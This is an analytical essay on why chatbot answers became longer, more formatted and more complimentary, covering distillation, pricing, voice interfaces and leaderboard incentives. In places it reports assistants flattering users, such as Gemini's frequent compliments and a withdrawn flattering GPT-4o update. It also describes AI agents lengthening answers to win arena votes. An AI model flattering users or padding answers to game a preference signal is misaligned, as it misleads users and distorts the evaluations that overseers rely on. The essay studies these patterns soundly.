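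Other open models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5, were far wordier than GPT-4. If they all learned from the same teacher model, their developers must have greatly changed the length of their answers afterwards. But they may just as well have had different teacher models, or been trained mostly on their developers' own data.

Findeis and colleagues print an example from 2026 in which several models explain what HTTP stands for. GPT-5.5 is brief, while the Claude and Mistral models use more bold type and emojis. Mistral is known for open models, and its model's answer is closer in style to Claude's than to GPT-5.5's. One prompt is far too little evidence to identify a teacher model, but OpenAI's style is no longer the only one a student model might resemble.

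Later training can also hide a teacher model's influence, so an open model that no longer sounds like ChatGPT may still have learned from it. *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (2024) found that each model family generally has its own writing habits, and it found some evidence that further fine-tuning can alter them. The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick show how much one developer can change a model's style, as their answers differed enormously in length and enthusiasm.

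Models can also resemble each other without deliberate copying. The web has been filling with chatbot answers since 2023, and a model can pick up their habits in pretraining. Two developers might also end up with similar styles because their annotators had similar tastes. A stronger test would compare a new open model with dated snapshots of several possible teachers, and include a control model whose developer is known not to have used any of their outputs.

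### Longer than the teacher

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers gives a student no systematic reason to write more than the teacher. If π_T is the teacher and π the student, the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_T}\big[-\log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = H(\pi_T) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term on the right, the entropy of the teacher's answers, is fixed. The second measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and reaches its minimum of zero only when the two are identical. A student that learned perfectly would therefore give answers of the same average length as its teacher's.

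This holds only for prompts like those in the training data. On other prompts, a student model can exaggerate what it has copied. When Wang and colleagues used prompts designed to elicit hateful text, ChatGPT produced toxic answers 27.7% of the time and GPT-4 10.6%, but the 13-billion-parameter model trained on ShareGPT did so only 2.5% of the time. The researchers suspect that such students had learned the habit of refusing too well. Students could also exaggerate length, but there is little sign of this in Tülu 2, whose two larger models wrote answers no longer than GPT-4's before preference tuning.

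Training on GPT-4's choices has no such limit, because GPT-4 can prefer an answer longer than any it would write itself. Ivison and colleagues give these average lengths on AlpacaEval for the possible teachers and for open models tuned on AI preferences:

| Model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 838 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 1,416 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 1,090 |
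| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 2,041 |
| Tülu 2 7B with DPO | 1,437 |
| Xwin 70B | 1,797 |
| Zephyr 7B | 2,721 |
| Xwin 13B | 2,748 |

Zephyr's answers were 2.5 times as long as those of GPT-4, which supplied its preference data, and about twice as long as those of the wordier version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that generated its example conversations. Zephyr was not copying GPT-4 Turbo either, since it came out in October 2023, a month before GPT-4 Turbo, and its answers were a third longer.

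GPT-4's preferences can't be the whole explanation for Zephyr's length either. Tülu 2 7B was trained on the same GPT-4 judgements with largely the same settings, yet its answers were about half as long. The two models had different base models and different supervised examples, and Ivison and colleagues left the cause to future work. Zephyr's longer answers gave it little advantage on this test, where it won 86.3% of comparisons and Tülu 2 7B won 85.1%.

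The OpenAI models that open models learned from were also changing. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers grew 69% longer between March and June 2023, months before the jump in length from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. Developers who collected new answers after each release would have passed these changes on to their own models. But the changes began at OpenAI, so copying by open models can't have caused them.

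## Can products, prices and greater ability explain it?

Products, prices and greater ability explain only part of the change. The product around a model strongly affects how much it writes. In a 2026 test, Gemini and Grok gave answers about nine times as long when users typed as when they spoke. Falling prices made long answers affordable, and complaints about a "lazy" GPT-4 gave OpenAI a reason to make its model more thorough. Working in steps can also make an answer longer and better. But these explanations mostly concern requests where extra text might be useful, and models also add text when a one-word answer would do. Nor do they explain the compliments or enthusiasm, unless companies wanted to keep users chatting, for which there is little public evidence.

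### Typed and spoken answers

A reader can use headers and bullets to skim a long answer for the part that matters, but a listener has to hear it in order. If developers fit answers to the interface, the same assistant should give shorter answers by voice than by text.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, tested this with one message of about 120 words, in which a distressed user describes a fight over a bottle of perfume that ended in a head injury. In July 2026 they gave it to each of four assistants 30 times by keyboard and 30 times by voice. These are the median lengths of the answers in words, with the number of spoken answers that told the user to get medical care:

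| Assistant | Typed | Spoken | Spoken answers advising medical care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 217 | 76 | 25 of 30 |
| Gemini | 404 | 44 | 25 of 30 |
| Grok | 388 | 42 | 10 of 30 |
| GPT | 118 | 113 | 21 of 30 |

Every typed answer advised medical care, so some spoken answers, especially Grok's, may have left this advice out because they were shorter. But GPT also gave the advice less often by voice, although its spoken answers were hardly shorter than its typed ones.

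Lee and colleagues link GPT's small gap to OpenAI's speech-to-speech system, in which one model listens and speaks without converting the conversation to text. I doubt this is enough to explain the gap, because xAI also describes its Grok Realtime as a speech-to-speech system, and Grok's spoken answers were the shortest. The Grok app may use a different system, though. A simpler explanation is that GPT's typed answers were already less than a third as long as Gemini's, which left less to cut.

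System prompts probably cause part of the gap for the other assistants. In an unofficial copy of a ChatGPT voice prompt on PromptHub's *OpenAI* pages, OpenAI explains that software will read the answer aloud, and asks for a sentence or two most of the time and no lists. Companies give similar advice to outside developers who build voice products. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) suggests two or three sentences per turn, and xAI's *Prompting Guide* suggests one or two, with no markdown, bullet lists or emojis.

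Google may also have trained its models to be brief when they receive audio. When Lee and colleagues sent their recordings to a Gemini model through the API without a system prompt, the median answer had 45 words, almost the same as in the app. The comparison is loose because the API model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the app used Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The test used a single, unusual prompt, but gaps this large suggest that long typed answers are a choice, since the same products can give much shorter ones. The interface can't explain change over time. ChatGPT's window displayed markdown both when GPT-5-Chat used a lot of it and when GPT-5.1-Chat used little. The interface also can't explain the padding of one-word answers, because Borisov and colleagues collected the padded answers through an API, with no chat window or system prompt. A model might carry habits from chat training into the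 API, but being able to display bullet points is no reason to use them when the answer is a single word, such as "Jupiter".

Another of the copied prompts suggests that OpenAI did not lengthen its answers to suit the product. According to PromptHub, in November 2023 OpenAI used a system prompt for text chats in ChatGPT's iOS app to tell the model to answer in a sentence or two most of the time and to use no emojis unless the user requested them. If the copy is genuine, OpenAI was asking for short answers on phones in the same month that it released GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote long ones.

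### Cheaper tokens

A long answer takes more computing power to produce than a short one, so falling prices could have removed a reason for brevity. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly prices fell between April 2024 and late 2025. They calculated what it cost to run each model on a benchmark, using the number of tokens it needed and the price per token, and then fitted this regression:

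$$\log P = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log\frac{S}{1-S} + \beta_2 t$$

Here *P* is the cost of running the benchmark, *S* the model's score and *t* the date, so β₂ measures how the cost changes over time for models with the same score. Among models that offered the best score for their price, the cost fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the yearly factor ranged from 1.7 for the lowest scores to 31 for the highest.

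Savings of this size could easily pay for longer answers. On AlpacaEval, the largest increase in length between versions of GPT-4 was 80%. If the price per token falls to a fifth of what it was within a year, an answer 80% longer costs 1.8 / 5 = 36% as much as before. But developers can also spend the savings on other things. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, which they attributed to larger models and longer reasoning.

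Their data start too late to cover the jump in length between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. That jump coincided with a price cut, which OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) lists among the reasons developers had moved to GPT-4 Turbo. Prices then kept falling while OpenAI's answers got shorter again, so low prices evidently allow long answers but don't cause them.

The same goes for output limits, which cap the number of tokens in one reply. They have risen greatly, but OpenAI's models could already write several thousand tokens in 2023. GPT-4 Turbo's answers on AlpacaEval averaged only about 500 tokens, and GPT-4's were shorter still, so the limit was not what kept them short.

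A more cynical explanation is that companies pad answers because they charge by the token. Borisov and colleagues calculate the customer's cost by multiplying the unneeded tokens by the model's price per token. In January 2024, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo's output to $0.0015 per 1,000 tokens. At that price, 150 unneeded tokens per answer would add about 23 cents to the bill for 1,000 answers. That could become a large sum for a company with billions of requests, but a customer who notices can ask for shorter answers or switch models.

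Some of the wordiest models came from developers who had no such incentive. Anyone could download Zephyr, for example, and run it without paying its developers for tokens.

Most of OpenAI's revenue also came from customers who paid a flat fee. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) puts ChatGPT's consumer subscribers at 35 million in July 2025. Even if they all had the $20 plan, they were paying at a rate of $8.4 billion a year, or 70% of the company's revenue. A subscriber pays the same for long answers as for short ones, so every extra token reduces profit. ChatGPT also had nearly 800 million weekly users by August, most of whom can't have been paying.

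If billing by the token encouraged padding, a model should be wordier when its developer sells it that way than in a flat-fee app. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, which would need the same system prompt in both places. Even then, billing would explain only length, because a developer earns no more from a compliment than from any other sentence with the same number of tokens.

### Harder tasks and the "lazy" GPT-4

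Answers might also have grown because people began to ask for more. According to *State of AI*, the average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 between early 2024 and late 2025, and programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11% to over 50% during 2025. But output grew more slowly than prompts, and reasoning text accounted for most of that growth in output.

OpenRouter mainly serves developers, and ordinary users may not have changed as much. In Epoch AI's poll of US adults in late 2025, 58% of those who had used AI in the past week had used it to look up information, 32% for help with writing and 18% for technical tasks. Looking something up often calls for a short answer.

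Harder requests can't directly explain the jump in length between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, because the jump also appeared on AlpacaEval, where every model gets the same instructions. They could have had an indirect effect if OpenAI responded to them by training the model to write complete programs and reports, and that training made its other answers longer too.

There is good evidence that users wanted more complete work. In November 2023, people began to complain that GPT-4 had become lazy. Digital Trends' *Here's why people are saying GPT-4 is getting lazy* quotes one user who wrote, "Write a table? Here's the first three lines." The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4* reports that others received incomplete answers when they asked for code.

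On 8 December 2023, OpenAI replied from ChatGPT's account that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional" (OpenAI, 2023). It said model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix. On 25 January 2024, it released a new snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo that it said would complete tasks such as writing code more thoroughly. A few days later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024).

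Users complained about unfinished work at about the time that OpenAI's answers became much longer. Both could happen at once because a model can explain too much and still leave a task unfinished. GPT-4 Turbo padded even one-line commands, and if someone asks for a full table and gets three rows and a paragraph of explanation, the answer is both wordy and incomplete. The request for brevity in the iOS prompt may have made the unfinished work worse, although it made an exception for long-form output. If OpenAI's fix worked, the prompt can't have been the only cause, because the fix changed the model itself.

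The complaints gave OpenAI a reason to make answers longer, but they came too late to explain the original increase, since GPT-4 Turbo's first snapshot already wrote long answers. OpenAI gave no figures for how the January update affected length. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", and GPT-4o, released the same month, had less excess length than GPT-4 Turbo.

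Users' demand for complete work doesn't explain why assistants padded one-word answers, because an answer like "Jupiter" is already complete. It doesn't explain bold type or praise either, since the users wanted the rest of the table.

### Working in steps and knowing more

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If it has to give the product of 17 and 24 immediately, it must find the answer in a single step. If it first writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, it only has to add two numbers already in the text. A longer answer can therefore be more accurate on hard problems, and a developer who trains a model to get such problems right may also be training it to write more.

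This reason for length weakened once models could work through problems in hidden reasoning text, which OpenAI introduced with a preview of o1 in September 2024. But hidden reasoning can't fully explain why OpenAI's answers got shorter. Excess length had already fallen with GPT-4o, which has no hidden reasoning, and GPT-5's answers to physics questions were short even when it had almost no time to reason.

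Written working also helps a model only if it comes before the answer. In the Jupiter example, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 both named the planet first, so the facts they listed afterwards can't have helped them find it. A model might still add such facts out of a habit of thoroughness learned on harder questions.

YapBench's results don't support the idea that newer models write more because they have more useful information to give. If that were the reason, more capable models should add more to a simple answer. But on factual questions, GPT-5 added less than GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, though it can surely supply more facts than either. Anthropic's large Opus 4.5 was also much less wordy than its small Haiku 4.5.

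Individual models also vary in wordiness from task to task. xAI's Grok 4 Fast had a median excess of 153.5 characters on factual questions but only 1.5 on requests for a command. It must have been able to explain those commands, so ability alone didn't determine how much it wrote. Borisov and colleagues conclude that needless length depends on how developers train their assistants and is not an inevitable result of scale or ability.

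Greater ability remains a good explanation for longer answers to hard questions, where the extra text may contain necessary working or useful detail. It may also explain some formatting, because a long set of steps is easier to follow as a numbered list. It does not explain why assistants use emojis or tell users they have asked a great question.

### Padding under uncertainty

People sometimes talk around a question when they don't know the answer, and language models may do something similar. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, gave 14 models questions from five collections, using only questions with reference answers of at most three words. They asked the models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could, and counted any answer longer than three tokens as verbose.

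Llama 3 70B gave the fewest verbose answers, at 13.6%. GPT-4o averaged 29.4% and reached 50.4% on questions about books and films. Some verbose answers repeated the question, such as "Pistacia has more species" in response to a question about whether the genus *Dracula* or *Pistacia* has more species. The correct answer was "Dracula". Others listed several possibilities, such as "Pig, donkey, rabbit" in response to a question about what costumes some teenagers had to wear. The correct answer was bunny costumes.

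Verbose answers were usually less accurate. The researchers measured the share of the reference answer's words that appeared in the model's answer. That share was, on average, 12 percentage points higher for concise answers. The measure favours long answers, which have more chances to include the right words, so the true gap in quality may be larger.

The researchers measured uncertainty in four models, and all four were also more uncertain when they wrote more. For the open models, they used perplexity, which is high when a model gives low probability to the words it writes. For the closed model, they used how much several answers to the same question differed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that uncertainty could lengthen an answer by changing how it begins. When uncertainty is low, one informative word stands out as the best way to start. When it is high, the probability is spread over many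 words, so the model may pick a safe opening, such as a word from the question, and then have to finish the sentence it started.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers asked for step-by-step answers with fewer than ten tokens in each step. On 100 questions from MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 81.0 when it kept its steps short and 56.4 when it didn't. This suggests that wordy steps tend to accompany wrong answers. It doesn't show that working in steps is harmful, because both groups of answers used steps.

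These results don't show that uncertainty caused the extra words, since a hard question could cause both wordiness and mistakes. The definition of verbose is also so strict that it includes "Pistacia has more species", which has only a few words too many, far fewer than the wordiest answers on YapBench.

Uncertainty about the answer is a poor explanation for padding when a model names Jupiter immediately and then keeps writing. Uncertainty may explain more of the extra text on YapBench's vague prompts, which don't make clear what the user wants. GPT-5 added far more text on those prompts than on factual questions, as one would expect if uncertainty about the request made it write more. Even so, asking the user a short question would have resolved that uncertainty.

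This explanation does not fit the change since 2023. Newer models are right more often, so they should have less reason to hedge, and their answers should have become shorter.

### Closing offers and follow-up questions

Many assistants end an answer by offering to do something more or by asking a question. A user who accepts the offer or answers the question sends another message, and people who use an assistant more may be more likely to keep paying for it. A company that wants to increase engagement might also want its assistant to be warm and complimentary, so this motive could explain changes in tone that the other explanations leave out.

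There is little public evidence of such a motive. In a ChatGPT voice prompt from May 2024, copied by PromptHub, OpenAI asks the model to keep the conversation flowing and never to try to end the chat. But in the same prompt OpenAI asks for short answers and tells the model "Don't monopolize the conversation". Even if OpenAI wanted people to keep talking, it evidently didn't think long answers would help. The instruction not to end the chat may also have a more innocent purpose, since a spoken conversation feels unnatural if one side keeps trying to finish it.

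Long answers may discourage further questions, because they take longer to arrive. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used delays caused by busy servers to study the effect of waiting. In about 324,000 conversations on the French arena compar:IA, each doubling of the wait in the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Delays also made people less likely to continue after a reply in a set of 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from the WildChat collection. The researchers accounted for answer length, so they measured the effect of waiting, not length. But all else being equal, a company that wants another message has a reason to keep answers short.

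Usage figures are inconclusive. According to Epoch AI, ChatGPT's users spent 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, only 6% more than in March. Gemini's users spent 11 minutes, an increase of about 120%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often complimented users, was available for most of that time, but new features or a different mix of users could also have caused the increase. A randomised trial in which only some users see closing offers would be much better evidence, and companies that test new models on a share of their users could easily run one.

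ChatGPT's follow-up questions also became much rarer from GPT-5-Chat to GPT-5.1-Chat. OpenAI may have found that they annoyed people, or it may never have intended them to hold users' attention.

Closing offers explain little of the padding on one-word answers. "Want to know more?" has 18 characters, more than twice GPT-5's median excess on factual questions, so at least half of its answers to those questions can't have included even an offer that short.

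## Can the drift be attributed to leaderboards?

Leaderboards probably account for some of the drift, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Developers have changed models' style in response to votes, as Meta did with its experimental Llama 4 Maverick. But ChatGPT was already wordy before Chatbot Arena opened, and the companies known to have used the leaderboard heavily did not all drift the same way. More importantly, hired annotators and arena voters like much the same answers, so private preference tuning could have produced a similar drift without any public ranking.

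### A world without the leaderboard

The causal question is what assistants' default style would have been by 2025 if no public pairwise leaderboard had existed. For a single model *i*, the leaderboard's effect is

$$E_i = Y_i(\text{leaderboard}) - Y_i(\text{no leaderboard})$$

where *Y* is some measure of style, such as average answer length on a fixed set of prompts. Researchers can measure only the first term. For the second they need a stand-in, such as a developer who ignored the leaderboard or a period before it existed.

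A world without Chatbot Arena would still have AlpacaEval, whose judge is a language model that tends to rate long answers higher. The question also covers the whole industry, including developers who never looked at Chatbot Arena. Their models might also have turned out differently without it, because they may have copied rivals who did look.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The relevant path here runs from arena votes to a model's rank, from the rank to the developer's decisions about training and release, and from those decisions to the model's default style. Votes can also reach developers directly, as data. When LMArena relaunched its site in May 2025, it promised developers user feedback "to help them improve their models".

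Human taste is a confounder because it influences both arena votes and the comparisons that developers collect privately, which also shape style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes strong preferences for length and formatting among the users of a rival leaderboard, so this taste isn't limited to Arena's visitors. Ability is another confounder, because a better model ranks higher and may also write longer answers to hard questions. Product changes affect style too, and they can coincide with a change to the leaderboard.

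A simple formula shows why shared taste is such a problem. Suppose that style changes by

$$\Delta S = aH + bR$$

where *H* is the strength of people's taste for long answers, *a* is its effect through private comparisons, *R* is the leaderboard's reward for length, and *b* is developers' response to that reward. If the leaderboard simply passes on people's taste, then *R* = *cH* and

$$\Delta S = (a + bc)H$$

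Suppose answers grew by 80 words. Private comparisons might account for all 80, or for only 20, with the leaderboard adding the other 60. The answers and votes would look the same in both cases, but removing the leaderboard would shorten answers by 60 words in the second case and have no effect in the first. To separate the two effects, researchers need something that changed the leaderboard's reward without changing people's taste.

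### Why vote regressions don't answer this

The regressions on arena votes estimate how an answer's style affects votes. A positive coefficient for length shows that developers had an incentive to make their models' answers longer. Attributing the drift to leaderboards also requires evidence that developers acted on that incentive, which the regressions don't provide.

The regressions are observational, so they provide uncertain evidence even of voters' taste. The French arena compar:IA has since shown that the randomised trials LMSYS hoped for are feasible. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen and colleagues used random assignment that began there in March 2026. When a visitor's opening prompt matched an earlier one, the site randomly showed either a fresh answer, which appeared gradually, or a stored answer from the same model, which appeared at once.

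The researchers compared 265 texts that visitors saw both ways. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. That 28-point gap is far larger than the advantage LMSYS estimated for a longer answer, so votes evidently depend on more than the text. Voters also judged the text less complete and more often called it incorrect when it appeared at once. Similar random assignment could properly measure the effect of length or bold type, but it wouldn't show what developers did with the result.

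### Timing

The tendency toward wordiness did not begin with the leaderboard, which opened on 24 April 2023. OpenAI had said five months earlier that ChatGPT was "often excessively verbose".

The largest measured jump, from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, came afterwards, in November 2023, but the leaderboard was still small. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analyses 1,260,967 votes between models with fixed versions, cast from May 2023 to August 2024. Only about 105,000 of them, or 8%, date from 2023. GPT-4 Turbo first appears in the log on 6 November 2023, the date in its name, so there is no sign that OpenAI tried it on voters beforehand. By contrast, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Pro appears about two weeks before the date in its name. The absence of earlier GPT-4 Turbo votes is weak evidence, however, because the log may omit tests under code names.

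The leaderboard could have mattered more for other companies. When GPT-4 Turbo arrived, it became the highest-rated model, and rivals could see that it was wordy. If they copied its style because of its rank, the leaderboard helped spread a style it had not created. But they might have copied it anyway, since GPT-4 Turbo was also a very capable model from the best-known company in the field.

The leaderboard explanation fits 2024 less well. Voting was much heavier that year, yet GPT-4o, released in May, had less excess length than GPT-4 Turbo on YapBench. The leaderboard could still have encouraged longer answers if something else, such as cost or users' complaints, pushed harder for shorter ones. Timing therefore rules out the leaderboard as the origin of wordiness, but not as something that later made it worse.

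### Developers' exposure to the leaderboard

If the leaderboard drove the drift, the developers who used it most should have drifted most. *The Leaderboard Illusion* provides rough measures of use: the number of private models each company tested in early 2025, and its estimated share of the Arena's data. The other columns below give the change in Findeis and colleagues' scores for bold type and verbosity between the first and last model of each family:

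| Developer | Known use of the leaderboard | Change in bold | Change in verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 private models, 19.2% of data | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| OpenAI | 20.4% of data | −1.12 | −0.81 |
| Anthropic | Ranked lower with a plain style | +0.76 | +0.35 |

Anthropic's models moved towards the voters' taste, Google's barely moved and OpenAI's moved away from it. Meta tested 27 private models, more than any other company, but the Llama 4 models it released had only slightly more excess length than Llama 3.3. If leaderboards had caused the drift, we would expect nearly the opposite.

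Comparing levels instead of changes is a fairer test of the leaderboard explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the wordiest and most heavily formatted of the ten models in Findeis and colleagues' study, and Google was one of the heaviest known users of the leaderboard. All the changes in the table come from models released in 2025 or later, when the leaderboard was already about two years old, so Google may have adapted to voters before the series began.

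There are also too few developers for this test to prove much. With four, ranking them by exposure and by drift would give the same order by chance once in 24 (4!) times. There is no clean group of unexposed companies to compare them with. By late April 2025, LMArena was advertising more than 400 models and more than 300 pre-release tests. Companies chose their own exposure, so one that wanted to please casual users might both test more models on the leaderboard and give them a chattier style.

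### The traits that grew

If developers followed leaderboard votes, they would have increased the traits that win votes. In the April 2025 regression by Chen and colleagues, the coefficient for length was about eight times the next largest positive coefficient. On that pattern, answers would have become much longer and slightly warmer and more formatted, with no increase in emojis.

The leaderboard explanation fits OpenAI's answers in 2023, when they became longer. It fits other changes badly. In early 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o use emojis more enthusiastically, although emojis had no benefit in this regression. Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented users far more often than GPT-4o did, although Liu detected no reward for flattery. Claude's score for bold type rose about twice as much as its score for verbosity, although voters rewarded bold type far less than length.

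Perhaps developers looked at raw votes rather than coefficients. Raw votes record which answers won, but those answers differ in many ways at once. In Chen and colleagues' simple win rates, neutral answers lost to every other tone except negative. A developer who saw only those figures might reasonably conclude that dry answers lose, and make a model warmer, emojis included. Chen and colleagues also noticed that recent models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than earlier ones.

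Arenas also differ in the styles they reward. In the French arena, where bold type counted for more than length, Zilinskas and colleagues found that adjusting for formatting moved Mistral's Large model from December 2025 from 3rd place to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. These voters evidently preferred Mistral's heavier formatting to GPT-5.3's plainer style, but this doesn't show that either company had the French ranking in mind.

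Even if the traits that leaderboard voters reward were exactly the traits that grew, this would not settle whether leaderboards caused the drift. Private preference tuning should favour the same traits if annotators share the voters' taste. A mismatch is more informative, because it points to causes other than a direct response to voters' average taste. Emojis and compliments are the clearest examples of a mismatch.

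### Versions of one model

Comparing two versions of the same model removes most differences in ability and company policy. Llama 4 Maverick had two such versions, but according to Meta, the released one did not include the tuning for arena voters.

*RSI Arena* provides ten more pairs. After the first round of voting, Huang and colleagues gave each of their ten AI agents the questions, answers and votes from its own model's battles (213 to 276 per agent). The researchers explained how they had collected the data but not what patterns it contained. One pattern was obvious, since the longer answer had won 72% of decisive votes across the first round. Each agent then had three days to improve its model.

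One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, and changed its system prompt and training answers to encourage longer replies. Another chose prompts and checkpoints with a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, agreed with votes about as well as answer length alone did. Five of the ten models then wrote longer answers. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from a median answer of 61 tokens to one of 508, and its rating rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's reference model to 35 below, even after adjustment for style.

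This is the most direct evidence that votes can change a model's default style without anyone asking for a particular style. It also shows that votes don't necessarily make answers longer. The answers from GPT-6 Astra's model shrank from 519 tokens to 305, and the model stayed level with the reference model after the style adjustment. Step 5 Preview's model gained 98 points relative to the reference model, while the length of its answers barely changed, from 326 tokens to 322.

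The study doesn't isolate the effect of the votes, because every agent received both votes and extra training time. Some of the models would probably have changed anyway. A median answer of 61 tokens is very short for a general assistant, so a developer might have lengthened it after reading a few complaints. The questions also differed between rounds, and the reference model's median length changed although the model did not. The agents trained on votes, not on a public rank, so thumbs-up ratings from a company's own users could have had the same effect.

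### When the default ranking changed

A change to a leaderboard's rules could separate the leaderboard's influence from that of people's taste. Chatbot Arena made such a change when it replaced the raw ranking with the style-adjusted one as its default. Voters' taste need not have changed then, but extra length and markdown no longer improved a model's position in the ranking most people saw.

LMArena seems to have made style control the default on its leaderboard in the second half of May 2025. Huang and colleagues date the change to May without giving a day. A copy of the leaderboard from 18 May in *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), a technical report on a Tencent model, still sorts models by raw score and lists the adjusted rank in a second column. LMArena's relaunch announcement of 27 May mentions style control as a feature but doesn't call it the default. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* begins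 on 14 July, too late to record the switch. Its 26 August entry says that the new search leaderboard is an exception and uses the unadjusted ranking, which implies that adjustment was normal elsewhere by then.

Longer answers still cost more to produce and take longer to read. Once length no longer raised a model's rank, a developer who cared only about the leaderboard should have cut it, along with unneeded bold type, headers and lists. The adjustment that Huang and colleagues copied from Arena covers only those four features. If the 2025 default covered the same four, it gave developers no new reason to change their models' tone.

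Later models did not behave this way. GPT-5-Chat, which joined the text leaderboard in August 2025, was wordier and more heavily formatted than GPT-4o, though its training may have been largely complete by May. Only its successor was shorter and plainer. Claude's use of bold type kept rising, and Gemini's hardly fell. Gemini gave far fewer compliments, but a style adjustment for length and markdown gave Google no reason to remove them.

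Developers may also have reacted before May. The adjusted ranking had been public since August 2024, and some companies were already using it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model shared first place with style control on 24 January 2025, four months before the default changed. If developers were already responding to the adjusted ranking, comparing models from just before and just after May would miss part of the effect.

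The site's new interface officially launched at about the same time, on 27 May. According to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, visitors could now continue after a vote with two new models, which received the winning answer as context. About 70% of votes were still the first in their session. Including the later votes lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the released Llama 4 Maverick. A developer watching its score that summer would have seen the combined effect of both changes.

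LMArena also found the style coefficients fairly stable over time, so voters' taste for length probably didn't shift suddenly when the new default was introduced. But changes inside the companies could still confound the test. OpenAI, for example, had just withdrawn its flattering GPT-4o update and had its own reasons to rethink ChatGPT's manner.

### A difference-in-differences example

The usual way to study a rule change is to compare a group that it affected with one that it didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second group's change from the first's. The numbers here are invented. Suppose one group of developers follows the leaderboard closely and another ignores it, and both answer the same prompts before and after the new default:

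| Invented average length in words | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers who follow the leaderboard | 400 | 340 | −60 |
| Developers who ignore it | 300 | 280 | −20 |

The estimate is

$$(340 - 400) - (280 - 300) = -40$$

so the new default appears to have shortened answers by 40 words. The comparison removes any constant difference between the groups, such as the 100 words by which they differed at the start. It also removes anything that affected both equally, such as a general move towards shorter answers.

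The calculation is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the new default. This parallel trends assumption almost certainly fails here, because in 2025 different developers' models were changing style in different directions, for reasons that include product decisions and user complaints. Suppose the companies that followed the leaderboard would have cut 30 more words than the other group anyway because their users found the answers tiring. They would then have shortened their answers by 50 words without the new default, and its true effect would be only −10 words.

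Subtracting the second group's 20-word cut could also make the new default's effect look too small. If developers in that group shortened their answers to imitate the first group, their cut was itself an effect of the new default. Such imitation is likely among companies that compete for the same users and study one another's models.

Drift is also harder to measure in answers from arena logs than in answers to fixed prompts. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* checks the answer lengths of 40 models whose versions were fixed, controlling for the opponent and the prompt's length and language. Only eight pass its test for stable length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, whose downloadable weights did not change, grew by 5.9% a month for nearly four months, or roughly a quarter in total. The cause may have been new kinds of questions or different server settings. A real response to the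 May 2025 change could easily be smaller than this growth.

### Voters became harder to please

Another possibility is that people's standards changed and developers responded. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* tests whether standards changed, using votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share averaged 17.1% over the period.

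The increase also appears without a regression. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-to-late 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose by 1.90 points a month among voters the researchers could follow for at least a month, so a change in who was voting can't fully explain the increase. The researchers identified voters by a code derived from a network address, so one code may sometimes cover several people.

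The ranking hardly changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Chen, Zheng and Zhu explain the difference with a threshold *r*, the quality an answer needs before a voter accepts it. If the two answers have perceived qualities *q_A* and *q_B*, the voter rejects both when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better one. Raising *r* increases the number of rejections, but it doesn't change which answer is better. Closer reading could have the same effect as a higher threshold, because a voter who notices more flaws gives both answers a lower *q*.

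This finding provides little direct evidence about style. The log contains no answer text, so we can't tell whether voters had begun to expect headers and long explanations or had grown tired of them. For pairs of models with stable answer lengths, the rise was smaller but still clear, at 1.16 points a month. Changes in length therefore can't explain the rise in those pairs, but changes in what voters wanted could.

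The stable ranking is weak evidence against a large shift in voters' taste. If they had come to like length much more, wordy models should have gained on concise ones. But the test compares stronger models with weaker ones, not longer answers with shorter ones, and gains and losses in different pairs of models could cancel out. The log includes the number of tokens in each answer, so someone could check whether the longer answer's chance of winning changed within the same pair of models. The same check isn't possible for bold type, headers or emojis because the log doesn't count them.

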